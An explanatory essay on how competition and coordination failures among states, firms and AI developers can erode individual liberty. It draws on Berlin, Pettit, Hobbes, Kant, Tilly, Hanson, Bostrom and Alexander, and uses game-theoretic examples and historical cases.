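# Competition, coordination failure and individual liberty under advanced technology

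## What individual liberty means and how competition can reduce it

Individual liberty is protection from interference by others and from living under a power that could interfere at will. Competition between states, firms or artificial intelligence (AI) systems can reduce it even when no competitor wants that. For example, a government may value the legal limits on its police but drop them because a rival has dropped, or might drop, the same limits. The traditional remedy is an authority strong enough to hold every rival to the same rules, but people then need protection from that authority's power as well.

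Liberty in this sense is narrower than liberal order, which is a set of institutions comprising markets, elected government, divided powers and individual rights. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib describe liberalism in roughly these terms in *Liberalism Forever*, as market economies under democratic government, with rights of property, contract, speech and voting. Liberty is something each person has to a greater or lesser degree, whatever institutions they live under.

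### Interference and domination

Most modern discussion starts from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1959), in which a person is free to the degree that no other human being interferes with what they do. Someone who cannot jump ten feet in the air is still free in this sense, because nobody is stopping them. Berlin called this "negative" liberty and contrasted it with "positive" liberty, or being one's own master, which he thought rulers could turn into an excuse for coercion. The Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library describes the text as the most contested of his works.

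Berlin argued that negative liberty concerns how far government reaches into a person's life, not who governs. A liberal-minded despot could therefore leave subjects a wide area of freedom, and a democracy could take much of it away. Berlin thought self-government might on the whole protect civil liberties better, but saw no necessary connection between the two.

The philosopher Philip Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner think a person can be unfree even when nobody interferes with them. Their stock example is a slave whose kindly master never gives an order but could start at any time. Pettit's test for domination has three parts: one party has the capacity to interfere with another, can do so at will and with impunity, and can do so in choices the other is in a position to make. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies this test to algorithms. Liberty as non-domination is the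 absence of such power.

Berlin's and Pettit's ideas of liberty differ on whether a government makes people less free by holding data it has not used. Suppose a government stores every citizen's messages, movements and purchases and can search them with AI in seconds without anyone's permission, but no official has yet opened a file. On Berlin's definition, the citizens are as free as before, because nobody has stopped them doing anything. On Pettit's test, they have already lost liberty, because officials can search the files and act on what they find, no court can stop them, and the choices at stake include whom to meet and what to write. Skinner took this position in an interview with Richard Marshall, when asked about British and American mass surveillance. He argued that the power to read people's e-mails takes away liberty even if nobody reads them, and that promising to use this power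 only for the common good does not prevent the loss.

Defenders of non-interference answer that talk of domination may be only an obscure way of describing how *secure* people are against interference, an argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* traces to William Paley in 1785. A government with the files is more likely to interfere than one without, and the ordinary definition can count that as a risk. Pettit replies that a very benevolent master is also unlikely to interfere, but is still a master. If only the risk matters, electing trustworthy people is as good a remedy as restraining them, but if domination matters, the remedy must be a control that works whoever holds office, such as a rule that officials need a judge's warrant before each search.

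The case also separates the two camps only while nobody knows about the files. Skinner pointed out that people start to censor themselves once they know, and both camps can call that a loss of liberty.

Neither freedom from interference nor freedom from domination seems to be enough alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a community whose rules settle the smallest details of life, but always through known, non-arbitrary procedures. Its members face little domination but have hardly any freedom of choice. This is a good reason to count both interference and domination as losses of liberty.

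### Two states and a warrant rule

In this example, two rival states each have a law that requires a warrant for AI searches of citizens' data, and each government must decide whether to keep it. The numbers below are each government's own rating of each outcome, counting its security and whatever value it places on the law. State A's rating comes first.

| | B keeps the rule | B drops the rule |
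|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the rule** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A drops the rule** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps the rule, A gets 3 by keeping it and 4 by dropping it. If B drops the rule, A gets 1 by keeping it and 2 by dropping it. So A does better by dropping the rule whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both drop it and get 2 each, though both would prefer the 3 they had when both kept it.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each confess although both would do better if both stayed silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that the argument only requires each player to know its own payoffs. The dilemma can arise even if neither government is hostile or confused about the other. Exchanging promises would not help, because each government would still gain by breaking its word.

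The result is a coordination failure, meaning an outcome that all the parties would trade for another but that none can escape by acting alone. It comes about through a race to the bottom, in which each rival drops a valued protection because the others might. Both arise easily in a multipolar world, which has several independent powers and no authority above them. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) argued that without such an authority to enforce agreements, states can end up worse off than they need be, even if all of them are content with things as they are.

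The outcome depends on the numbers, though. Suppose a state that drops the rule alone gets only 2.5, perhaps because warrantless searches turn up less than officials hoped. Each state now prefers to keep the rule if it expects its rival to keep it (3 against 2.5), but still prefers to drop it if it expects its rival to drop it (2 against 1). This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, and it can end with both states keeping the rule or both dropping it. Mutual assurance is enough to save the rule, because once each state is confident that the other will keep it, neither gains by dropping it.

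A government does better by keeping the rule only if the chance that its rival keeps it is above two thirds. If *p* is that chance, keeping the rule yields 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average and dropping it yields 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*). A government that has no idea what its rival will do, and so puts the odds at even, should drop the rule. Jervis described how voicing a suspicion can make the other players more likely to defect, which then makes the suspicion reasonable.

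In another version of the original table, the score for keeping the rule alone rises from 1 to 2.5, because a state can defend itself well enough without the extra searches. A state now does better to keep the rule if its rival drops it (2.5 against 2), but still does better to drop the rule if its rival keeps it (4 against 3), so the likely result is one state with warrants and one without. Jervis thought the fear of being exploited was the strongest force behind these spirals, and that states which can withstand being cheated can also wait and see.

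The last change keeps the original scores but adds an enforcer, who fines any state 2 points for dropping the rule. A state that drops it alone now scores 2 instead of 4, and if both drop it, each scores 0 instead of 2. Each state therefore does better by keeping the rule, whether the other keeps it (3 against 2) or drops it (1 against 0). Any fine above 1 point would have the same effect. Both states keep the rule and score 3, so the enforcer never collects a fine, but it now holds the power to impose one.

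### Three threats to liberty

**Rivals abandon protections.** The original game is the simplest example, and it applies to firms as well as governments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on what very rapid AI progress would require of society, describes more conscientious actors lowering their standards to keep up.

One anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, expected market pressure to push firms to release models even when they understand internally that serious harm is probable. This is a forecast, not a measurement of how often firms do this.

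A real rivalry may not fit the game. Governments may have the scores wrong. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 that recommended building a railway towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It set out what would follow if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone, and if both built, but never mentioned that neither might build. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) similarly argues that in AI policy the choice between security and regulation is false and that politicians have chosen to see an arms race. If a warrant rule reduces security only slightly, the 4 in the table is wrong and there is no dilemma. Rivals also meet more than once. Jervis notes that defection stops being the only rational choice when the game repeats indefinitely, since each side can then respond to the other's conduct. That works less well for secret searches, which a rival may not notice for years.

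The scores in the table are the governments', not their citizens'. A government that dislikes warrants might score both governments dropping the rule at 3 and both keeping it at 2. It would then drop the rule willingly and use competition only as an excuse. Its citizens would lose the same protection, but a treaty between the two governments would not restore it.

**Freer societies lose to less free ones.** Suppose state A keeps its warrants on principle while state B drops them, and the scores represent wealth and military strength. After ten rounds, A has 10 and B has 40. If strength decides which states survive or which ones others copy, warrants become rare even though A kept them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) reports an argument of this type by MacInnes and colleagues (2024), that a seemingly beneficial technology can leave people worse off by making unequal forms of state more competitive.

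The argument that competition reduces liberty depends on whether freedom is a handicap. Goldstein and Salib give reasons to think it often isn't: prices reveal knowledge that no planner has, and elections let a country remove bad rulers without bloodshed. If those advantages are worth more to a state than the searches, competition favors freer states. States are also hard to destroy. Jervis quotes Adam Smith's remark that "there is a great deal of ruin in a nation", and a country can survive with a modest disadvantage for a very long time. The argument is therefore much stronger for a technology that gives a large and sudden lead than for one that gives a small edge.

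An enforcer that can fine states for dropping their warrant rules can itself threaten liberty. Like the government with the unopened files, it has a power it has not used. By Berlin's definition the arrangement looks excellent, since the warrant rules still protect citizens and nobody pays a fine. Pettit would want to know who controls the enforcer and whether it could fine a state for something else.

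The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes wanted an absolute ruler to end civil conflict. In Skinner's account to Marshall, Hobbes accepted in 1640 that people who submit to such a ruler for peace give up their liberty. By 1642 he had redefined liberty as the absence of external obstacles, so that the ruler's subjects could still count as free.

Enforcement does not have to mean domination. Republican writers accept that an agency can have discretion without arbitrary power, provided that known rules or the people concerned reliably control it. But an enforcer strong enough to discipline great powers may be too strong for anyone else to control. An enforcer might also arise without any agreement, if one state wins the race outright. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on competition to build AI far beyond human ability, concludes that even if the United States won, the resulting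 distribution of power would be unlikely to preserve liberal democracy.

### When competition protects people

Competition can also help people by giving them somewhere else to go. Exit is the ability of people or capital to leave one jurisdiction for another. It fits into republican accounts of liberty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says that a master's hold weakens if his power shrinks or if his subjects come to depend on him less. A citizen who can move to a rival state depends less on their current one.

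In the warrant game, people and businesses moving between states could remove the incentive to drop the rule. Suppose that when one state alone drops it, enough of them move to the other state to shift 1.5 points between the two. The state that drops the rule then gets 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, and the state that keeps it gets 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. Each state now does better to keep the rule, with 3 against 2.5 if its rival keeps it and 2.5 against 2 if its rival drops it. Any shift above 1 is enough, the same threshold as for the fine, and no one has to create an enforcer. This effect is easy to overlook because the formal models of technology races published since 2013 mostly concern the rivals themselves.

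Moving to another state preserves people's liberty only if that state still has the rule protecting it that their own state has dropped. A single authority over all states would remove this option. People must also be able to afford the move, and leaving does not erase the files a government already holds on them.

The effect of competition also depends on what the businesses that move prefer. Skinner told Filip Biały, in *Freedom, Silent Power and the Role of an Historian in the Digital Age*, that a powerful investor in a poor country can get lower taxes and weaker environmental standards without asking, because the government knows what it stands to lose. If the businesses that move prefer a state with no warrant rule, the 1.5 points shift in the opposite direction, so the only state to drop the rule scores 5.5 and the only state to keep it scores −0.5. The record of rivalry between states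 since 1650 gives some evidence of which effect has been stronger.

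## Rivalry between states and personal freedom before AI (1650 to 2000)

Political writers have long disagreed about whether danger from abroad makes people less free at home. Alexander Hamilton and the German historian Otto Hintze thought it did. Immanuel Kant at one time thought nearly the opposite, that a ruler without rivals has little reason to leave anyone free. History has good examples of both. The outcome seems to have depended largely on what rulers needed from their subjects, and on whether those subjects could refuse it or leave.

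### Hobbes and Kant on world order

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argued that without a common power there is no law, and without law nothing is unjust. Nobody is safe in that condition, because even the weakest person can kill the strongest by stealth or with the help of others. He thought that people naturally love liberty for themselves and dominion over others, but submit to a sovereign for safety.

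Hobbes did not ask for a sovereign over the sovereigns, though the same reasoning seems to call for one. He compared kings to gladiators who never lower their weapons, but he thought their subjects could still work and trade behind the forts, which made anarchy among states much less miserable than anarchy among individuals. He was judging seventeenth-century warfare, and his view is harder to accept once a war can destroy a country's cities within hours.

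Kleingeld explains in *Kant's theory of peace* that Kant thought true peace, as opposed to an armed standoff, required states to be republics and to join a voluntary league. He defined a republic as a representative government with divided powers, in which the citizens who would pay for a war have to agree to it. His *Perpetual Peace* (1795) also proposed a ban on borrowing for war, because credit, which he described as an English invention, gave rulers more money for war than any treasury could and made wars too easy to start.

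Kant accepted that, in principle, states ought to submit to common laws just as individuals do. But he thought existing states would refuse, and he preferred separate states, even quarrelsome ones, to a single world monarchy. He argued that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would turn into a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy.

Kant's league cannot compel its members. In the warrant game, it could assure states about each other's conduct but could not fine them, so it could not stop a state that gains by cheating whatever its rival does. He hoped that republics would want to cheat less.

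Kant also thought rivalry between states did some good. In *Idea for a Universal History* (1784), he argued that a ruler who restricts civil freedom damages trade and so loses strength against other states. Two years later he gave China as an example of a country that had no powerful enemy to fear and, for that reason, no freedom left. Kant knew little about China, whose Qing emperors had in fact fought large frontier wars. His claim about trade is stronger, since it assumes only that free people produce more of what a ruler wants.

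### How war built strong states

Hamilton argued against rivalry between states in the eighth of the *Federalist* papers (1787). He wrote that continual danger drives even the nations most attached to liberty towards standing armies and institutions that weaken civil rights. He was arguing for the American union, because he thought thirteen separate states would arm against one another and lose their freedom. He thought Britain had escaped this because, as an island, it needed only a small army at home.

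Hintze later turned this into something like a law, that freedom in a state varies inversely with the military and political pressure on its borders. German writers often credited the idea to the English historian J. R. Seeley. Meisner corrected them in *Über den Zusammenhang von innerer und äußerer Politik* (an essay on how domestic and foreign policy are connected), explaining that Seeley had said similar things in his Cambridge lectures but that the precise formula was Hintze's. In a 1906 lecture, Hintze explained part of the mechanism by pointing out that a state can turn an army on the population it lives among, while a navy is of little use against an enemy at home.

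*War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (Tilly, 1985) describes how rulers built strong states without planning to. They fought to hold off their competitors. They needed taxes and loans to pay for the fighting, and officials, courts and police to collect the taxes. The officials remained when the war ended, and taxes rarely fell back to their old level. Tilly compared these rulers to racketeers, who create a danger and then charge people for protection from it.

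According to Tilly, rulers bargained with people who resisted vigorously, conceding guarantees of rights, representative institutions and courts of appeal. These concessions limited what rulers could do in later wars. Resistance worked best when part of the ruling class joined it, as the English gentry did against Charles I.

Personal freedom also depended on how much a ruler had to extract from the population. Brandenburg-Prussia tried to match the armies of much larger neighbors from a small population, and the effort militarized and bureaucratized much of German social life. England had a rich commercial economy, so its government could tax trade at the ports, which took far fewer officials than taxing land. It also spent less on soldiers.

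The British case doesn't fit Hintze's formula well, at least in its crude form. Tilly reports that British taxes rose from 15 to 24 percent of national income during the Napoleonic Wars, almost three times the French level. One of the freer states in Europe was thus also one of the most heavily taxed while it was fighting for its survival. Parliament's consent probably made the taxes easier to raise. This freedom had limits, since the navy seized merchant sailors and forced them to serve, and property owners had the most say over taxes.

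Tilly warned that his essay contained "no evidence worthy of the name", and later researchers have disputed parts of it. *War Interaction Capacity and the Structures of State Systems* argues that leaders always have rivals at home, so they try to extract as much as they can however much competition they face from abroad. It also argues that outside competition produces centralized states only where states are packed closely together and already have reasons to rule directly. If the paper is right, a ruler with no foreign enemies would not necessarily tax or police people any less.

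Bargaining between rulers and subjects also fails when a ruler can get the means of war from someone else. Tilly argues that before the twentieth century, a state that neglected war was likely to disappear. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union armed client governments, which could then survive while concentrating on controlling their own populations. Rulers who relied on mass armies often had to offer the vote, but these client governments needed little from their subjects.

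### The garrison state

In *The Garrison State* (1941), the American political scientist Harold Lasswell predicted that permanent military rivalry would shift power from businessmen to "specialists on violence", officers who had also learned management and propaganda. Bombers had exposed civilians to the same dangers as soldiers, so governments would organize everyone for war. The new rulers would require everyone to work, and would distribute income more evenly to keep up morale. Elections and legislatures would stop mattering, though the rulers would go on talking about democracy. Lasswell thought this future was probable, but that people might still avoid it.

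The United States then spent four decades in the kind of rivalry he had described and did not become a garrison state. The political scientist Aaron Friedberg explained why in *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000). Americans distrusted central power, their constitution gave opponents of a stronger state many chances to block it, and business groups had their own reasons to oppose it. Congress never passed President Truman's plan for universal military training. The government came to buy most of its weapons from private companies, and it ended the draft in 1973. Military spending fell from about 14 percent of national output in 1953 to under 5 percent by 1979.

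Friedberg thought this restraint helped the United States win. It pushed Washington towards nuclear deterrence and advanced technology, which cost less than matching Soviet manpower, and it left most of the economy in private hands. The Soviet Union came much closer to Lasswell's model and exhausted itself.

This is good evidence that a free state can survive a long rivalry, but it is one favorable case. Unlike Prussia, the United States was richer than its rival, had an ocean on each side, and had weapons that made invasion almost unthinkable.

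Friedberg's evidence is also mostly about taxes, conscription and industry. The record on surveillance is worse. The FBI spied on and sabotaged lawful political groups from the 1950s to 1971, and the National Security Agency secretly collected telegrams until 1975. Congress investigated, and in 1978 it passed a law requiring court orders for intelligence wiretaps inside the country. The United States in effect adopted a warrant rule during a rivalry with a state that had nothing comparable, contrary to the prediction of the original warrant game.

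### Leaving for another jurisdiction

Rivalry between states can protect people who are able to move. In the first volume of *The Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* (1776), the historian Edward Gibbon argued that a Roman who offended the emperor had nowhere to run, because the empire covered the whole civilized world he knew. In the divided Europe of Gibbon's time, a tyrant's victim could cross a border to safety and perhaps publish his work there.

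Hobbes, for example, fled England for Paris in 1640, wrote *Leviathan* there, and went home after the book offended the exiled royalists and the French clergy. His argument for an undivided sovereign reached its readers partly because England and France had different rulers.

Ordinary people found it harder to leave. When Louis XIV outlawed Protestant worship in 1685, he also forbade Protestants to emigrate, and his officials sent men they caught at the border to row in the galleys. Well over a hundred thousand people got out anyway. The ruler of Brandenburg-Prussia offered them land, tax relief and their own churches because he wanted skilled subjects. Tilly uses Brandenburg-Prussia to show how military pressure can regiment a society, but that pressure was also partly why the state took in people fleeing persecution.

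Political division did not always protect individuals. Some of the worst witch hunts took place in small territories of the Holy Roman Empire, where local judges had little supervision. In northern France, the high court in Paris reviewed death sentences for witchcraft and overturned many of them. People accused by their neighbors needed a higher court that could overrule the local one much more than they needed the option of moving to another principality.

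In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), the economist Charles Tiebout modeled competition between towns for residents under ideal conditions. Each town offers a package of taxes and services, and people move to the town whose package suits them best, so towns learn what residents want without a vote. The model requires that people move freely, know what every town offers, have many towns to choose from, and live on dividends so that jobs do not tie them down. It also requires that one town's choices not affect another's. These conditions are demanding, and a refugee meets almost none of them.

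Barry Weingast, a political scientist, applied a similar idea to the restraint of government in a 1995 article on what he called market-preserving federalism. He started with the problem that a government strong enough to protect property is also strong enough to take it. In his solution, local governments regulate their own economies, a central government keeps trade open between them, and nobody bails out a local government that overspends. A local ruler who confiscates wealth then loses investors to other provinces. The central government must also be unable to abolish the arrangement at will, and Weingast gave much attention to how that limit could hold.

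His examples were eighteenth-century England, the nineteenth-century United States and China after its market reforms. The last two show how little this restraint may do for personal liberty. Chinese provinces competed for factories while the Communist Party jailed dissidents, and the household registration system made it hard for workers to settle where they wanted. In the United States, the Constitution protected slaveholders' property by requiring free states to return people who had escaped from slavery, so enslaved people could not gain legal freedom by fleeing to another state.

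After emancipation, Black Americans who left the South gained a good deal of freedom, and about six million left between 1910 and 1970. Southern officials worried enough about losing cheap labor to arrest recruiters from Northern firms. But decades of departures were not enough to end legal segregation in the South, which lasted until Congress and the federal courts acted against it.

### Do standards race to the bottom?

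The longest-running argument about races to the bottom concerns American company law. A company can incorporate in any state, regardless of where it does business, and that state's law then governs relations between its managers and shareholders. Delaware earns a large part of its public revenue from companies incorporated there. William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974) that because managers choose the state, Delaware had written its law to please them in ways that harmed shareholders. He wanted national minimum standards.

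Ralph Winter, a law professor, replied in 1977 that managers also need investors. If Delaware let managers cheat shareholders, people would pay less for shares in Delaware companies. Those companies would struggle to raise money, and a buyer could take them over cheaply and replace the managers. On this view, competition between states should push the law towards whatever investors value.

The evidence fits Winter slightly better. Roberta Romano found in 1985 that share prices tended to rise around the time companies changed their state of incorporation, usually to Delaware. Robert Daines found in 2001 that Delaware companies had been worth more than similar companies elsewhere, but Guhan Subramanian found in 2004 that this advantage held only for small companies, and only until 1996. None of these findings suggests the collapse Cary feared. However, many states passed laws in the 1980s that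 made hostile takeovers harder, which weakened Winter's mechanism by protecting managers from the threat that was supposed to discipline them.

Share prices also reflect only what happens to shareholders, so they might rise after a law that harmed workers or neighbors. Child labor laws are therefore a closer comparison for personal protections. In 1916 Congress banned interstate trade in goods from factories that employed young children, and the government's lawyers argued that states without limits had an unfair advantage over states with them. The Supreme Court struck the law down in 1918. Lasting national limits came only in 1938, but most states had passed some limits of their own by then. Competition between states seems to have weakened and delayed these protections without preventing them.

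In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel collected cases of standards rising. California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and carmakers met them because they could not afford to lose so large a market. Once they had paid for the cleaner technology, they had less reason to oppose strict rules elsewhere and sometimes had reason to want them. German manufacturers that already sold cars in California supported tighter European limits, which were harder on their French and Italian competitors. Vogel also noted that meeting environmental rules usually cost firms little compared with wages or materials, so governments had little to gain by weakening the rules.

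This works for the product itself, which an inspector can test at the border, but much less well for how a country treats the people who made it. A government can jail its critics and still export the same steel. Since 1930, American law has barred imports made with forced labor, but enforcing the ban means finding out what happens inside foreign factories.

Competition has thus tended to raise protections when the people who wanted them could withhold something that rulers or firms needed, such as investors' money or Californians' purchases. It has tended to lower them when the people harmed could neither leave nor bargain, or when a foreign threat was so great that a ruler could not wait for consent. Child workers had almost no bargaining power and depended on others to act for them.

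### When useful inventions make people worse off

Technology can change who has bargaining power. In *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), MacInnes and colleagues argue that useful inventions can do harm by favoring unequal states. They write that under competition, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people," a line that *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes.

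Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose average well-being is 5 in equal societies and 2 in hierarchical ones, and the equal societies are slightly stronger, with a strength of 10 against 8. A new crop raises well-being by 1 in both. It adds 1 to the strength of the equal societies but 6 to that of the hierarchical ones, because rulers can store the grain, tax it and feed soldiers with it. The hierarchical societies are now stronger, by 14 to 11. If the equal societies lose wars or copy their rivals until only hierarchies remain, average well-being everywhere is 3. People who began in equal societies are then worse off on average than before the crop, even though it raised well-being in both kinds of society.

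Farming is a likely historical example of competition pushing people to adopt a technology that left them worse off. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Google DeepMind, told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that the median person's health and welfare probably fell between the agricultural and industrial revolutions. In his view, a technology only makes a change possible, and military and economic competition forces people to make it. A group can ignore an invention until a neighbor uses it to gain an advantage.

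The archaeology supports part of this story. Bowles and Fochesato argue that a culture of aggressive egalitarianism may have prevented lasting wealth inequality until the Late Neolithic. New farming methods then made material wealth more valuable relative to labor, and elites concentrated power in early proto-states. People had been farming for thousands of years by then, so farming alone cannot have been enough to produce lasting inequality. Elites gaining power over their own neighbors is also a different process from hierarchical states defeating egalitarian ones, although both may have contributed.

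Dafoe's clearest case is Japan. Its Tokugawa rulers restricted firearms for more than two centuries, until an American fleet arrived in 1853 and forced the country to open to trade. Within a few decades Japan had rebuilt itself along Western lines. Dafoe overstates the case when he says the Japanese lost firearms technology altogether, since farmers kept many old guns to scare off animals. But he is right on his main point, that Japan could choose its own path only as long as stronger states left it alone.

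It is less clear that the Japanese lost freedom when the ships came. The Tokugawa government had forbidden its subjects to leave the country on pain of death, persecuted Christians, and fixed people's rank by birth. Under foreign pressure, the government that replaced it let commoners choose their occupations and move around the country, because it wanted an industrial economy. It also imposed a heavy new restriction, conscription, in 1873. Whether a particular farmer's son ended up freer probably depended on whether the army took him.

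Governments seem to adopt technology faster when they have more rivals. *Technological Change and the International System* finds this pattern over the past two hundred years and links it to leaders' fear of attack or coercion. This supports the first half of the selection argument, that competition spreads inventions, but doesn't show whether those inventions favor equal or unequal states. Industrial technology arguably favored more equal states for a long time, because factories needed educated workers and customers with money to spend.

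The second half of the argument is difficult to test. Wiblin objected that a nuclear-armed country such as Britain does not plan its housing or cities around the risk of invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a great deal, but said that leaders also copy what works because they anticipate the threat. He acknowledged that another observer could attribute the same behavior to ideology, such as a belief in capitalism or military greatness. If the objection is right, a country is freer to refuse a harmful technology than the selection argument suggests. *Gradual Disempowerment* is more pessimistic about AI, warning that if some countries give up its economic benefits to keep their people in control, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least influence.

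## Could competition produce a future nobody chose? (1998 to 2023)

Between 1998 and 2023, several writers asked whether competition could determine humanity's long-term future largely regardless of what people preferred, much as it once spread farming. They relied mostly on thought experiments, some set millions of years from now, so their conclusions depend heavily on their assumptions. Nick Bostrom and Scott Alexander, two of the most influential, concluded that only a power without rivals could stop the process.

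### Settlers who spend everything on expansion

The economist Robin Hanson came to the problem through the search for extraterrestrial life. The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman had argued that aggressive civilizations would destroy themselves and leave the galaxy to peaceful ones. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) instead asked which settlers would be leading after a very long race to colonize space, whatever the first settlers had wanted.

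In Hanson's model, space is nearly empty apart from "oases" such as stars. A ship, which Hanson calls a seed, lands at an oasis, builds up resources there and sends out more seeds, most of which perish on the way. Whoever reaches an oasis first keeps it, because nobody can enforce property rights ahead of the frontier. Settlers differ in what they want, and technology has stopped improving. The average number of new colonies that each frontier colony founds is then

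G = R / (C × A)

where R is the colony's resources, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to arrive. If G is above 1, frontier colonies multiply, and some can afford to give up a little growth for more speed. They pull ahead and become the new frontier. This continues until G falls to 1, when nobody can go faster without dying out.

Suppose a frontier colony gathers 1,000,000 units of resources, each seed requires 100 units, and one seed in 10,000 arrives. The colony launches 10,000 seeds and founds one new colony on average. A neighbor that uses a tenth of its resources for art launches 9,000 seeds and founds an average of 0.9 colonies. At that rate, the neighbor's line at the frontier shrinks to about 0.5 percent of its starting size after 50 generations. Colonies that make art can last longer by traveling more slowly, but other settlers will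 already occupy the best oases when they arrive.

Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, added that people could prevent this race only by coordinating before it began. Nothing travels faster than light, so a government at the center could not catch settlers who had a long enough lead. In an email discussion with Wei Dai, Hanson (1998) said that the resources needed to catch them grow roughly exponentially with that lead. Hanson gave at least a 5 percent chance that the 2008 paper's assumptions would fit at least 5 percent of our descendants. He also thought that frontier settlers could find value and happiness in their hard lives.

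One reply is that the race may be too short for selection to have much effect. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that Hanson's settlers make many short hops, while ships that cross very long distances would need only a few generations, so it allows for different strategies from Hanson's. In the example above, the art lovers' line still has 81 percent of its starting size after two generations.

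In a 2012 post on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium, Carl Shulman imagined a contest between "Eudaimonians", who fill star systems with happy people, and "Locusts", who only want to expand. He concluded, in the post's title, that spreading happiness seems little harder than just spreading. A patient civilization can expand as fast as the Locusts and turn to what it values once it is safe, but it must still want those things after a very long time without them.

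### Bostrom's argument for a singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied similar reasoning to human minds. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) criticized the belief that evolution will keep producing better forms of life because it has done so until now. Observers can only find themselves on a planet where evolution produced observers, so they can infer little from evolution's success on Earth about how likely that success was.

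Bostrom described two ways things could go wrong in a world of "uploads", human minds scanned from brains and run on computers. In the first scenario, the Mindless Outsourcers, uploads find it cheaper to buy specialized mental modules than to do their own thinking. They outsource arithmetic first, then talking, and finally making decisions. Those who insist on doing these things themselves lose out to more efficient rivals. The economy could end up rich and complex with no conscious being left to enjoy it. In the second, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers remain conscious but spend all their time on drudgery, because humor, friendship and play no longer help anyone compete.

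Competition leaves people more room for enjoyment today than it would if populations could grow quickly. Incomes have risen because economies grew faster than populations, which grew slowly because babies take years to mature and many people want few children. An upload, a human mind running on a computer, could copy itself almost at once. If uploads doubled every week, there would be about a thousand times as many after ten weeks. No economy could keep up, so average income would fall towards subsistence unless someone limited copying.

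Bostrom saw problems with the hope that art and play would survive as a way of showing off, like a peacock's tail. Uploads would not need to attract mates to reproduce, and an auditor could inspect their abilities directly. Some displays also have little value in themselves, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed for prestige by destroying their own wealth.

The argument for a singleton starts from the assumption that unguided competition leads to one of these outcomes. Bostrom calls beings with rich, enjoyable lives "eudaemonic". If only some beings choose such lives, the others will grow faster. Society must therefore either prevent ruthless competitors from appearing or change the conditions so that eudaemonic beings can compete.

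Bostrom thinks trying to prevent new traits from arising would fail. Error checking could stop copying mistakes, but new traits also arise when minds learn or combine modules, and a society could prevent that only by banning all experimentation. Even without new traits, some people alive today would gladly give up leisure to make more copies of themselves.

Changing the conditions could mean taxing outsourcing and subsidizing eudaemonic minds. Bostrom gives three reasons why a free market alone would not protect such minds. Stronger competitors might steal from them or take resources that nobody owns yet. Their values might drift over the generations. And even if everyone wanted eudaemonic beings to exist in the far future, each person would leave others to pay for it.

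A single country could adopt these taxes, but selection would resume between countries. Suppose two countries start out equal, and one grows at 3 percent a year while the other accepts 2 percent so that its people can enjoy themselves. After 300 years, the second country has only about 5 percent of their combined wealth. If it foresaw this, it might abandon its policy much earlier. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with one independent decision-making power at the top, could sustain such a policy, because it would have no outside competitors.

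This last step is the weakest. The slower country in the example is still about 380 times richer than when it started. Bostrom would still call the result a disaster, because the faster country has used up resources that could have supported better lives. But the people of the slower country lose their way of life only if their neighbor can conquer them or pressure them into changing. If defense takes few enough resources, they can keep living as they do.

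Bostrom's conclusion is also less drastic than it sounds, because he defines a singleton broadly. The term covers a world dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, and even a moral code that people everywhere enforce. But any singleton must prevent internal challenges to its constitution, whereas citizens of a free country can usually amend theirs. Bostrom acknowledged that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent, and he left open whether anyone should try to create one now.

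### Multipolar traps

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander brought these ideas to a much wider audience with *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). The title refers to Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, which blames the miseries of modern life on the ancient god Moloch. Alexander uses the name for incentives that lead people to outcomes none of them wants.

One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but its waste costs every farm $1 a month, so when they all pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farm runs one, each earns $700. A farmer who switches off the filter then earns $999, while the others drop to $699. Every farmer has the same incentive to do this, and if they all do, they earn nothing again.

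Alexander called situations like this multipolar traps. People competing for one thing get a chance to compete better by sacrificing something else they value. Those who take it prosper, and the rest must copy them or drop out. In the end, everyone has about the same relative position as before, but the thing they sacrificed is gone. His ten examples include arms races, sweatshops and tax cuts to attract business. He also gave four milder examples in which competition wastes resources without driving people to the bottom, such as scientists who keep using poor statistical methods because better ones would yield fewer exciting results.

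His most extreme case develops a passing remark of Bostrom's about a "dictatorless dystopia". Everyone in an imaginary country must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who refuses, objects, or fails to enforce the rules. All the citizens hate this arrangement, and no ruler benefits from it. It continues because each citizen expects the others to enforce it.

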